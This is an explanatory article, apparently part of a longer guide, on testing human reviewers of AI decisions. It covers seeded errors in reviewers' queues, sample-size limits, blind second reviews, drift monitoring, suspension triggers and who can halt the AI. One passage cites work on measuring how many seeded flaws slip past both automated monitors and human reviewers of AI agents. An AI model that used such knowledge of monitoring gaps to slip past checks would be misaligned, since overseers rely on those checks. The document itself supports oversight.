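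A planted item is useful only if people who find it also find real ones. In covert tests, the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items, and officers found 79% of the items. An officer whose score on the planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, so the scores identify better officers, at least at this airport. But the scores overstate how many real threats officers would find, because officers caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items.

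One reason is that some planted images look artificial. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, officers at an international airport judged about a third of them unrealistic. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* warns that such images could undermine the tests. In Britain, the company QinetiQ checks the images for quality and consistency on behalf of the government and the aviation regulator. A bank or hospital could similarly ask someone outside the review team to check its seeded cases.

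The airport's data also don't show how often officers raised false alarms, so an officer who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score. An organisation that tests its reviewers should seed correct outputs as well as wrong ones, so it can also measure how often reviewers wrongly override the AI.

### How much a small test can show

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, their catch rate in the test is 60%. But chance alone could easily produce that result for reviewers whose true rate was anywhere from about 46% to 72%. Larger tests narrow the range:

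| Errors caught | Likely range for the true catch rate |
|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 46–72% |
| 120 of 200 | 53–67% |
| 300 of 500 | 56–64% |

If the lender gives each of its ten officers one seeded error a day, it gets 50 results a week for the team but needs ten weeks to get 50 for any one officer. The seeded cases also replace ten real reviews a day. They take up much more reviewing time than seeded errors at an airport, where an officer looks at a bag for a few seconds.

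This makes it risky to judge individuals quickly. Suppose all ten officers have a true catch rate of 60%, and the lender disciplines anyone who catches fewer than half of 50 seeded errors. There is about a 45% chance that at least one officer will fail by bad luck. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommended pooling enough data before judging anyone and accounting for each image's difficulty.

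### Protecting staff and customers

Reviewers should know that the organisation uses seeded cases, roughly how often, and what happens if they miss some. They shouldn't know which cases are seeded until they have decided them. Feedback soon afterwards helps them learn from each miss. EU rules require extra training for airport security officers who score below a threshold, which seems a better first response than a penalty. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores, but this gives officers a reason to warn one another about the test cases.

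*Human review*, part of the ICO's material on auditing AI, lists similar "mystery shopping" exercises, in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

A seeded case must never affect a real person. The lender can build its cases from closed applications that the AI got wrong, changing names, dates and other identifying details. Once the officer decides, the software should stop the case before it triggers a letter, a payment or a change to a credit record. If the officer tries to phone the applicant, the software should reveal that the case is a test and record that the officer asked for more information. Hospitals need to take even more care with planted scans, which shouldn't delay urgent cases or be attached to a current patient's record, where another doctor might act on them.

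The lender should also exclude seeded cases from its ordinary statistics and from the AI's training data. Otherwise it might conclude that the AI had become worse, or train the AI on the planted mistakes.

Seeded cases in the reviewers' queue can't reveal errors that never reach the queue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns AI agents that work inside AI companies, proposes measuring the share of seeded flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The lender could do this by submitting test applications at the start of the process. Its selection rule sends about 88% of wrong refusals to officers, who catch 60% of those. The whole process therefore catches about 53% of wrong refusals, but a test of the officers alone would show 60%.

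### Second reviews, outcomes and appeals

Seeded errors may be unrealistic, and they include only mistakes that someone thought to plant. A blind second review can find others. Another person judges a sample of real cases without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision.

A second review can also give a rough estimate of how many errors both people missed. Suppose each reviewer finds 60 errors in a batch, and 36 of them are the same. The second reviewer found 36 of the first reviewer's 60 errors, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, there were 100 in total. The two reviewers found 84 between them, so both missed about 16. But errors that are hard for one person to find are usually hard for another, so the true number missed is probably higher. A second review also won't find errors that nobody could have spotted from the file.

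Later outcomes can reveal some of those errors. According to PathologyOutlines, when a cervical smear shows a new high-grade abnormality, American laboratories look back at the patient's negative smears from the previous five years. But the person who rechecks an old slide knows what happened next, which can make a faint abnormality look obvious. Mixing the old slides with ordinary ones would give a fairer result. The laboratory also won't hear about patients who moved away or stopped coming for tests.

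The OCC noted that it may take lenders 18 to 24 months to see whether a borrower is creditworthy. A refused applicant leaves no repayment record, so some large lenders approved everyone for a short time, with low credit limits for people they would normally have refused, according to BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study*. Even a known outcome doesn't settle whether a decision was right, because a sensible loan can go bad when the borrower falls ill.

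Successful appeals reveal errors sooner and often come with evidence that neither the AI nor the reviewer had. But most people don't appeal, and those who benefit from a mistake have no reason to. An appeal may also succeed only because the applicant has sent a missing document, so the lender should record the reason for each reversal.

### Watching for drift

An AI can get worse because its software changes or because the cases do. Individual reviewers are badly placed to notice. In the heart-sound experiment, most physicians didn't realise that the AI was failing. Part of the reason is that one reviewer sees too few errors to tell a real increase from chance. If the error rate in the lender's 4% group doubled to 8%, the ten officers together would go from correcting about 30 of these errors a week to 60, far outside the normal variation. One officer would go from 3 a week to 6, but an officer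 who averages 3 will have a week with 6 or more about once every 12 weeks even if nothing has changed.

Reviewers can spot some warning signs without knowing the right answers. The OCC recommended regular reports comparing the scores and characteristics of all applicants with those of the people in the model's development data. A sudden rise in low scores might mean that the lender is attracting different customers, or that the software has started to misread payslips. The report can't identify the cause, but it shows the lender where to audit.

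A model can also keep ranking people correctly while its predictions become too optimistic. In the OCC's example, there were originally 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200, and later only 30, so the share of bad accounts rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. Higher scores were still safer than lower ones, so a check of the ranking would not have revealed the change. A lender that picks cases for review by a fixed score would need to move its cut-off.

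### What should trigger action?

The organisation should choose its triggers before it sees the results, because it is easy to find reasons why a bad figure doesn't count. The ICO's *Human review* asks organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. The lender might use these triggers, with invented figures:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
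| 5 or more wrong refusals in a four-week audit of 300 confident ones | Stop automatic refusals in that group |
| The team catches fewer than 25 of 50 seeded errors in a week | Check workloads and review times, then repeat the test with new cases |
| The refusal rate or the mix of applicants leaves its normal range | Audit the affected applications that week |
| The same serious fault appears twice, such as monthly pay recorded as annual pay | Suspend the AI for that type of application the same day |

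The first trigger would cause a false alarm in about 2% of audits if the true error rate were still 0.5%. If the rate had risen to 3%, the audit would detect the increase about 95% of the time. The second trigger would cause a false alarm about three times a year, which is acceptable because the response is only to investigate.

As alternatives to suspension, the OCC's 1997 guidance suggested moving the cut-off score, restricting the model to certain customers or replacing it, but warned that a new model could take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate. A bank could also do nothing if it was reasonably certain that the change was small and temporary. That option needs a deadline, because a permanent change will do more damage the longer the bank waits.

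### Who can suspend the AI?

A named person should have the authority to suspend the AI without first asking the department that benefits from its speed, and someone else should have that authority when they are away. The Federal Reserve recommends making clear who is responsible for each stage of a model's use and taking conflicts of interest into account. Reviewers should be able to halt an individual case and report a suspected fault directly to the person who can suspend the AI.

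The people who found the problem with U.S. Bank's limits on alerts couldn't fix it. FinCEN, the US agency that fights financial crime, later penalised one of the bank's officials personally, saying that subordinates and regulators had warned the official about the limits. A written record of each warning, the decision that followed and the reasons for it would make a similar failure harder to hide.

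The organisation also needs a way to keep working while the AI is suspended. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long a substitute process will run while developers repair the AI, and being able to switch to partly or fully manual decisions. For the lender, that could mean taking in fewer applications for a while, because its officers can't take over all the AI's work.

Missed errors also need to be found and fixed quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the time from an AI's action to the first warning, from the warning to a human review, and from the review to a fix. If the error rate among the lender's 700 confident refusals rose to 3% and the audit took four weeks to reveal it, the AI would have wrongly refused about 350 more people than usual. Stopping the AI would not help those people, so the lender also has to find the refusals made since the fault began,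 review them and contact the applicants it should have approved. It should restart the AI only after the repaired version has passed a new audit that includes the kind of case that went wrong.
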